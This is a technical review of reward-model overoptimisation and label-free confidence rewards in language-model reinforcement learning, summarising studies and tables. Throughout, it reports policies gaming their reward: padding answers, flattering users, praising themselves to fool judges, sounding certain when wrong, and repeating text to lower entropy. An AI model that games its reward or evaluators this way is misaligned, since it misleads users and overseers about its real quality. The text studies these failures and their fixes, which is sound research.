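Here α reflects how much true reward early optimisation gains, and β how quickly further optimisation loses it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still fit the results for n up to 60,000.

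Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. A policy five times as large started out better but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality. Errors of this kind therefore slow improvement but don't reverse it.

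Gao and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better among the labelled pairs, the model may learn that length is good. Those pairs included no ten-page answers, because the old policy never wrote any. A policy rewarded for length soon does, and the fixed reward model can only extrapolate. Training then favours the outputs that the reward model scores too highly. An answer key avoids this problem, because if the right answer is 12, it stays 12 however the policy writes.

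The gold model was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. A logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but linear growth fitted badly. They tested best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of finished outputs, not reinforcement learning.

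### Length, style and flattery

Current reward models have biases that a policy can exploit in this way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model on *RewardBench 2*. To measure the effect of length, they had a model lengthen correct answers to school mathematics questions from about 170 words to about 480, then checked whether the reward models still ranked them above wrong answers. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

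Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, so training a policy on them rewards it for sounding certain when it is not.

Reward models did worse on flattery. Fein and colleagues took only the questions that a reward model got right by itself and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a single direction from a reward model's internal activations reduced the length and hedging biases, with little loss of general accuracy. This did not work for flattery, because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

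Prompted judges strongly favor formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Other pairs matched an answer with a padded version of itself. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer version minus the share against it, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

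| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who read a sample of only 30 formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the two outputs, a well-known problem in earlier judges, had almost no effect on the judges' choices. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their biases differ so much that newer judges need their own tests.

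Reward models learn some biases from their labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models favour vague and jargon-filled answers far more than people do, but that people share much of the models' bias towards agreement. More labels of the same kind would not correct that shared bias. Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising length may push the policy towards flattery or a confident tone, which also raise the score.

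### Outputs that fool the judge

A bias found on a fixed test set does no harm until a policy learns to exploit it. Wang and colleagues introduced one bias at a time by adding 0.5 to a judge's reward whenever the output had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers.

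The self-praise run on medical questions ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8. In the matching run on instruction-following, the score on a test with exact instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model picks the better answer, that policy scored slightly higher than before training, and the same self-praise may well have raised its score.

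Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges with no planted faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B to apply the rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and had three leading models from different companies check them. They then counted how many criteria all three models rejected.

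On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited, the panel rejected 39% at the first check and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini typically erred by crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge is therefore worth using, although it doesn't remove the problem.

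The rubric can also be at fault. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer should contain is far easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

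HealthBench scores kept rising under the stronger judge, but they don't settle which verdict is right, because HealthBench also puts about three-quarters of its weight on things a response should include. The increase in incorrect claims is a good reason to side with the judges that had no rubric. Still, these are single training runs, and models did all the judging.

### What fresh labels, ensembles and KL limits repair

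Developers can address the cause by collecting fresh labels. After a stretch of training, people compare outputs from the current policy, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the possible benefit. Dividing the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. The calculation, which they did not test, assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Each round also requires new human comparisons.

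KL limits reduce the damage from a flawed reward model but don't fix the model. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Theoretical work by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons would raise it by only about 0.7 units.

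An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because a response that one model overrates can still get a low score from another. But models trained on the same labels can all overrate the same responses. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

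Some fixes are specific to rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and fixes them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing during training. It also grades outputs every 20 steps with a second, stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a sign of hacking, though a constant gap is harmless.

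Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising.

### When the policy is its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy itself in place of a separate reward model. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, then grades them using a second prompt. The grades determine which responses form preference pairs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on those pairs, and the updated policy writes and grades the next round of responses.

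After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. Yuan and colleagues found that the model also became better at grading. They argue that this removes two limits of ordinary RLHF, in which human labels limit the reward to human ability and a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the policy. But AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge, so part of the gain could come from qualities that such judges overrate. DPO does not prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the 2022 curve to DPO and similar methods and finds the same rise and fall.

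A written grading scheme and the model's existing ability to apply it replace the human labels. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the usual prompt, which awards up to five points: one if the response is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, a third if it usefully answers the basics, and so on. People still decide what counts as good, but they do it once, in the prompt, instead of for every pair of responses.

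The ability to grade often comes from labels too. In that work's own experiments, the researchers built grading examples from existing preference pairs. They had Llama 3 70B score both responses in each pair and kept an example only if the preferred response scored higher.

A judge that changes with the policy avoids one weakness of a frozen reward model because it always grades its own latest outputs. However, it receives no new information from outside. People who label fresh outputs can notice that the answers have become padded or wrong, but a policy that has come to favour padding is likely to give padded answers high grades.

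This weakness is clearest in mathematics, where earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). Points for relevance and usefulness do not test whether a calculation is correct. The paper proposes having the model judge one reasoning step at a time, which makes each judgement easier, but the same model still does the judging.

The guarantees in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) apply less directly to such judges than the term "self-rewarding" suggests, because they cover a version in which the reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own output. That version has no grading prompt or written verdict, and it rewards an output simply because the model was already likely to produce it.

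## Can a model's confidence serve as its reward?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. These probabilities tend to concentrate on a few tokens when the material is familiar and to spread out when it is not. A confidence reward scores the output by how concentrated they are. It needs no answer key, second model or grading prompt, and it works on any output, including essays and programs that have no final answer to extract.

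### Four confidence scores

Let T be the number of tokens in an output, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p_t the distribution from which the policy draws token y_t. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and log V when all tokens are equally likely. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from U, the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of 1/V:

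KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V · p(v))

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. The four rewards combine such quantities over an output.

| Reward | Formula | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t) | none |
| Negative token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p_t) | 0 |
| Negative trajectory-level entropy (mean log-probability) | (1/T) Σ log p_t(y_t) | 0 |
| Sequence probability | the product of p_t(y_t) over all tokens | 1 |

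Mean log-probability and sequence probability depend on which tokens the policy sampled. If a rollout contains a token that had a 1% chance, both scores drop. Self-certainty and token-level entropy are computed from the whole next-token distribution at each position, regardless of which token was sampled there.

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how entropy and self-certainty differ. With natural logarithms, the values are:

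| Next-token distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| (0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.003 | 5.52 |

For (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. The self-certainty is −¼(log 2.8 + 3 log 0.4) = 0.43.

Entropy weights the logarithm of each token's probability by the probability itself, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Entropy cannot go below zero, so once it reaches 0.17, it can fall by only another 0.17. Self-certainty weights every token equally and has no upper bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Each further hundredfold cut in the three small probabilities adds roughly 3.5 to self-certainty. Raising the most likely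 token's probability from 0.97 to 0.9997 increases self-certainty twice as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.97, although it changes what the policy writes far less.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so an unbounded reward does not by itself produce larger updates. But confidence scores, like reward model scores, almost never tie, so training keeps pushing the policy towards higher confidence even on questions it always gets right. On those questions, an answer key would give every response the same reward and would no longer affect training.

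### Self-certainty in place of the answer key

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) proposed self-certainty as a way to pick the best of several finished answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a training reward. Its method, Intuitor, is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the correctness score.

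They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with seven rollouts per problem. For comparison, they trained it with the true answers and with majority-vote pseudo-labels. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a given program's output. The scores are percentages.

| Reward during training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
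|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| true answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Without using any answers, training on self-certainty produced most of the improvement in mathematics that training on true answers did, and it did better on code despite training only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers the whole output instead of only the final answer. The policy trained on self-certainty tended to explain its reasoning before writing code, while the policy trained on true answers usually wrote the code immediately.

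However, the advantage in writing code did not hold for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 20.0 on LiveCodeBench when trained with true answers and 19.0 when trained with self-certainty. The 3B model's gain also depended on the KL penalty. Without it, the LiveCodeBench score fell to 8.1, below the untrained model's. The mathematics gains came within the first ten updates, after which the 3B model scored 61.8 on MATH500 and 81.1 on GSM8K, slightly higher than at the end of training.

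Intuitor also worked on two other model families. It raised the MATH score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6 to 47.6 and that of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 30.2 to 37.2. Training with true answers raised the scores to 49.4 and 37.4. Intuitor failed on Llama-3.2-3B-Base, whose accuracy stayed near zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this model could not follow the chat format, so it had no useful behaviour for the reward to strengthen.

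### Rewards for low entropy

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both entropy rewards in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, summing over the output instead of averaging. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and a related 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 coding prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. For comparison, they trained on the same prompts with correctness rewards, using GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

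| Training | Mathematics, average of five tests | Coding, average of two tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO with correctness rewards | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO with correctness rewards | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| token-level entropy reward | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| trajectory-level entropy reward | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| direct entropy minimisation | 40.2 | 22.8 |

In the last row, Agarwal and colleagues minimised entropy as an ordinary loss and sampled only one output per prompt. This took about a thirteenth of the computation and produced most of the gain in mathematics but almost none in coding.

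Results on a validation set determined when each reinforcement learning run stopped. If those results are accuracy scores, as is usual, choosing the stopping point requires labelled questions even though the reward does not. The stopping point matters more when the reward is confidence than when it comes from an answer key, because long training on confidence often lowers accuracy.

The entropy rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.6 to 41.0 and 41.6, while correctness rewards raised it to 52.0. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends on what the model can already do.

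Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reported better results for instruction-tuned models. They tested RENT, a method that rewards a model for low average token entropy across its output, on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2 to 82.3 on MATH500 and from 11.0 to 27.0 on AIME 2024. A control run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 77.4 and 15.6, so better formatting explains only part of the gain.

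RENT trained models on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. Those results are useful for adapting a model to a fixed set of questions, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, RENT scored higher than the format reward for three of the six models and lower for the other three. Only the Mistral model gained more than a point over the format reward. Several of the models were already close to the maximum score, so they had little room to improve.

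Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived the sequence-probability reward from majority voting. If a policy samples two outputs independently, the chance that they are identical is

Σ p(y)²

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This is also the average probability that the policy gives to its own samples. Raising it makes the samples agree more often, without any need to extract final answers and count votes. The method is called RLSC, for reinforcement learning via self-confidence.

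Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions for 10 or 20 steps. Its MATH500 score rose from 51.4 to 72.6, though they note that the untrained model often failed to function properly under their evaluation. To stabilise training, they suggest adding a constant such as 0.1 to each output's probability before using it as a weight. A long output with a probability of 0.00003 then gets a weight of 0.10003, so nearly all long outputs count equally and the model's confidence in them hardly affects the update.

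*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, on a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of test material. Memorised test questions are therefore unlikely to explain every gain from lowering entropy. But Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines a gain of about 25% on MATH500 from raising entropy.

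### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models on MATH with three confidence rewards and measured accuracy every 20 steps. The table shows their self-certainty runs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training steps | Base, MATH500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH500 | Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
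| 0 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 86.0 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 75.6 | 59.1 | 80.2 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 74.5 |

The base model improved and then declined, while the instruction-tuned model declined from the start. The base model's early gain came almost entirely from formatting. Before training, it got 291 of the 500 MATH500 problems right, but put only 260 of those answers in the required format. After 20 steps it got 289 right, 288 of them correctly formatted. After 40 steps it got only 261 right. An instruction-tuned model already follows the format, so it has less to gain from better formatting.

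Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' starting entropy. They averaged the parameters of the two models in different proportions and trained the mixtures on self-certainty. Models with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less showed little or no gain. This threshold could help predict which models will benefit. But mixing in more of the instruction-tuned model also improves formatting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of high entropy from that of having formatting errors to fix.

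One example shows how rewarding confidence can first help and then harm. The task was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit. After 40 steps of training on the token-level entropy reward, it answered correctly and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the coefficients incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" also became rarer during training on the self-certainty reward.

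These results conflict with Intuitor's. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same problems with the same reward, but Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2 on MATH500 after 58 steps, while Zhang and colleagues measured 49.6 after 60. Training settings may explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ made a 7B model deteriorate after a brief improvement, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ kept it stable.

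Training on confidence does not always reduce the accuracy of instruction-tuned models. Intuitor improved one Llama model, and RENT improved several models on the same questions used to train them. Zhang and colleagues tested only one pure instruction-tuned model, so their result is a reason for caution with such models but does not establish a general rule.

### How a policy games each score

Sequence probability favours short outputs. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. A policy can raise this reward by leaving out its reasoning. Summed log-probability has the same bias, because every extra token lowers the total.

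Averaging removes this penalty, since the mean log-probability is −0.105 for both outputs, but it rewards adding predictable text. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, and the policy then repeats one sentence for another 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.01. The overall average falls to about 0.26, so the reward improves although the answer is the same. Repetition is an easy way to lower the average because, after a few repeats, the model assigns almost all the probability to the correct next token.

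He and colleagues observed both effects when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on *DAPO* questions, tuning the settings separately for each reward. With sequence probability, the policy grew more confident but its answers became far too short (length collapse). With either entropy reward, it padded its outputs with repeated text (repetition collapse). Training with self-certainty degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

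They suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably reduce length collapse. It probably would, but that average is their trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in the same experiment. Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off. Summed log-probability quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's outputs and lowered its accuracy, while averaged log-probability made Qwen2.5-1.5B's outputs too long. Under an entropy reward, the 1.5B model eventually wrote the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

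Self-certainty is also an average, so adding easy text can raise it. Zhao and colleagues compared online scoring, in which the current policy supplies the probabilities, with scoring by a frozen copy of the base model. At around step 100, the policy trained against the frozen copy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its outputs became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run with online scoring stayed stable, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

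Their experiments with larger models weaken that conclusion. When they applied the original settings to Qwen2.5-7B, again with online scoring, the model answered the question and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and more as training continued. To stop it, they had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more rollouts. Online scoring therefore makes this exploit less likely but does not rule it out. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, instead of using it to compare rollouts, also led to collapse.

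Self-certainty is not always the safest choice either. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-3B, both entropy rewards had collapsed by step 40, while self-certainty had not. The order was reversed on Qwen3-4B, where after 80 steps token-level entropy had raised MATH500 accuracy from 59.1 to 78.8 and self-certainty had lowered it to 52.2.

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes VIGOR, a recent variant that also had to deal with length. VIGOR calculates how much training on each output would change the model's parameters, and rewards the outputs that would change them least. This is closely related to confidence, because a token to which the model already assigns high probability produces only a small gradient.

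1. For each rollout, compute the gradient of the average negative log-probability of its tokens.
2. Take the length of that gradient vector, ‖g‖, and multiply it by √T.
3. Rank the rollouts from the largest result to the smallest, and give them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.

The factor √T is necessary because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Outputs of about 250 tokens had an average gradient norm of 180, compared with 90 for outputs of about 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by √T made the two almost equal. Without this correction, the policy wrote longer and longer outputs and its accuracy collapsed.

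After training on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8 on three mathematics tests with VIGOR, compared with 66.5 with Intuitor and 67.1 with true answers as the reward. But all three methods lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.2 to about 43.

### Does confidence track correctness?

All these methods assume that the policy is more confident when it is right. Zhao and colleagues found that correct MATH500 answers had higher self-certainty than wrong ones, and that the difference was clearest after Intuitor training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they pooled answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same question. A model tends to be both more confident and more accurate on easy questions, so a pooled comparison can show a strong relationship even if confidence doesn't help identify which of eight answers to the same question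 is right.

Prabhudesai and colleagues showed that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. This is consistent with successful training, but it doesn't show that confidence was higher for the correct rollouts. They also found that confidence correlates with accuracy most strongly in the last few tokens, around the final answer, and hardly at all in the early ones. Averaging confidence over the whole output puts most of the weight on the reasoning tokens, where confidence is less informative.

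A more direct check needs a sample of labelled questions from the intended task. For each question, the developer samples several rollouts, pairs every correct one with every wrong one, and calculates the share of pairs in which the correct rollout has the higher score. For example, three correct and five wrong rollouts make 15 pairs, and if the correct rollout scores higher in 12 of them, the share is 80%. A share of 50% means that the reward does not help separate correct from wrong answers to that question, and a lower share means that wrong answers tend to score higher. The spread across questions matters too, because some questions can be well below 50% even when the average is above it. The check also has to be repeated during training, because the policy may become confident in its mistakes.

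A result on one task may not carry over to another. Agarwal and colleagues also tried their method on predicting a person's values from statements about that person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 65.9% accuracy, and none of their versions raised accuracy above 66.3%. They suggest that the model's confidence reflected general assumptions from pretraining, which did not fit the individuals in the test.

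Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. A policy that is equally likely to write "so x is 12" or "hence x = 12" has high token-level entropy at that point, even if it always gives x the same value. Semantic entropy, the subject of the next section, avoids this by grouping outputs with the same meaning before measuring uncertainty.

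## What does semantic entropy measure, and what happens when it is minimised?

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to help users judge when to trust a language model's answer, not as a training reward. Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording, so semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead.

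### A detector of arbitrary answers

The method has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that a reader who knows the question could infer either one from the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c), then compute the entropy over groups: H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

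Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two leaves two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled sentence pairs, to decide which answers entail each other. They checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on a reading comprehension test.

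Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy over whole answers. A simpler version, which counts the answers in each group instead of using the model's probabilities, worked about as well.

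The detector targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. Resampling exposes this kind of error, but not one that the model repeats every time, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. All the answers then fall into one group, the entropy is zero, and the model looks reliable. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch such errors.

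The 79% figure also comes from comparing answers to different questions. Semantic entropy is a single number for each question, so it can show that a model is less reliable on one question than on another, but not which of its eight answers to the same question is right. It also cannot serve directly as a GRPO reward, because every rollout in the group would get the same score and every advantage would be zero.

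### Rewarding the larger groups

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang et al.) solved this problem with Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which rewards each rollout according to the size of its group. Each step works as follows.

1. The policy samples G rollouts for a question, 7 in the mathematics experiments and 12 in the others.
2. A program takes the final answer from each rollout and compares it with one member of each existing group. The rollout joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one.
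3. Each rollout's reward is its group's share of the sample.
4. If the entropy over groups is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, training skips the question.
5. For the remaining questions, GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy, without a KL penalty.

In the running example, four of the eight rollouts end in 15, three end in 12, which is correct, and one ends in 9. The semantic entropy of these answers is 0.97 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares EMPO with majority vote, which gives a reward of 1 to the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest, and with a reward based on the true label.

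| Final answer | Rollouts | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage | Advantage, single winner | Advantage, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 4/8 | +0.77 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 12 (correct) | 3 | 3/8 | −0.26 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/8 | −2.32 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Both label-free rewards reinforce the wrong answer. EMPO penalises the runner-up, which is correct here, less than the other reward does, but it penalises the answer that appeared only once much more.

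The graded reward can favour a runner-up as well as the most common answer. Suppose that among 12 rollouts, one answer appears four times, another three times, and five others once each. The average reward is (16 + 9 + 5)/144, or about 0.21. The runner-up's reward is its share of the rollouts, 0.25, which is above average, so the update makes that answer more likely. A reward given only to the most common answer would make it less likely. EMPO can therefore reinforce two answers when the others are scattered, though at most one of the two can be right.

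When the answers form exactly two groups of unequal size, EMPO and majority voting give the same advantages, because GRPO's normalisation maps shares of 5/8 and 3/8 to the same values as rewards of 1 and 0. If the two groups tie, EMPO makes no update, while majority voting has to break the tie.

The entropy thresholds are meant to prevent reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues argue that answers to very high-entropy questions are unreliable, and that further training on very low-entropy ones risks overconfidence. Complete agreement and complete disagreement already produce no update, because all the rewards are equal. The thresholds matter for near-extremes, such as a split of seven to one, where the entropy is 0.38 and the single dissenting answer would get an advantage of −2.65. Skipping that question avoids penalising the dissenting answer if it is correct, but the entropy is the same whether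 or not the seven are right. The thresholds would probably not exclude the running example, because its entropy is close to the middle of the possible range of 0 to 2.08.

### Where the reward leads

With many rollouts, a group's share approaches p(c), the probability that the policy gives an answer with that meaning. The average reward is then the sum of squared shares:

S = Σ p(c)²

This is also the chance that two independent rollouts agree. In the running example, it is (16 + 9 + 1)/64, or 0.41. The slope of S with respect to the policy's parameters is

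∇S = 2 Σ p(c) ∇p(c)

A policy update treats the rewards as fixed numbers, so with a reward of p(c), its average direction is Σ p(c) ∇p(c), which is half of ∇S. Without GRPO's normalisation of the advantages, EMPO would therefore follow the gradient of S on average. Normalisation changes how much weight each question gets, so the full algorithm does not exactly follow the gradient of S averaged across questions.

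When a single group has all the probability, S reaches its maximum of 1 and semantic entropy falls to zero. Maximising S still differs slightly from minimising entropy, because a reward that minimised entropy exactly would be log p(c) instead of p(c), and the logarithm penalises rare answers more heavily. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe EMPO as minimising entropy approximately. The sequence-probability reward in the previous section has the same form as S but counts each exact wording separately, so paraphrases compete with one another, whereas EMPO counts them in the same group.

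S is 1 whether every rollout ends in 12 or every rollout ends in 15. In the running example, only 15 has a positive advantage, so repeated updates would tend to make every rollout end in 15. Accuracy would then fall from 37.5% to zero while the reward rose to its maximum. Semantic entropy would also stop being useful for detecting errors on that question, because resampling exposes only arbitrary errors and training would have made this one consistent.

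*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, says that minimising entropy is informative only if the starting model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the intended task. For EMPO, that correlation has to hold among the answers to each question, and the group of correct answers usually has to be the largest.

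### Results against an answer key

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 mathematics questions and general Qwen2.5 models on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics, economics and computer science. They compared EMPO with GRPO, which used the reference answers. The mathematics scores are averages over five tests.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO with labels | EMPO |
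|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 28.1 | 42.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 30.7 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 59.6 | 58.8 |

The comparison with GRPO is more informative than the gain over the untrained models, because those models improve a great deal when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

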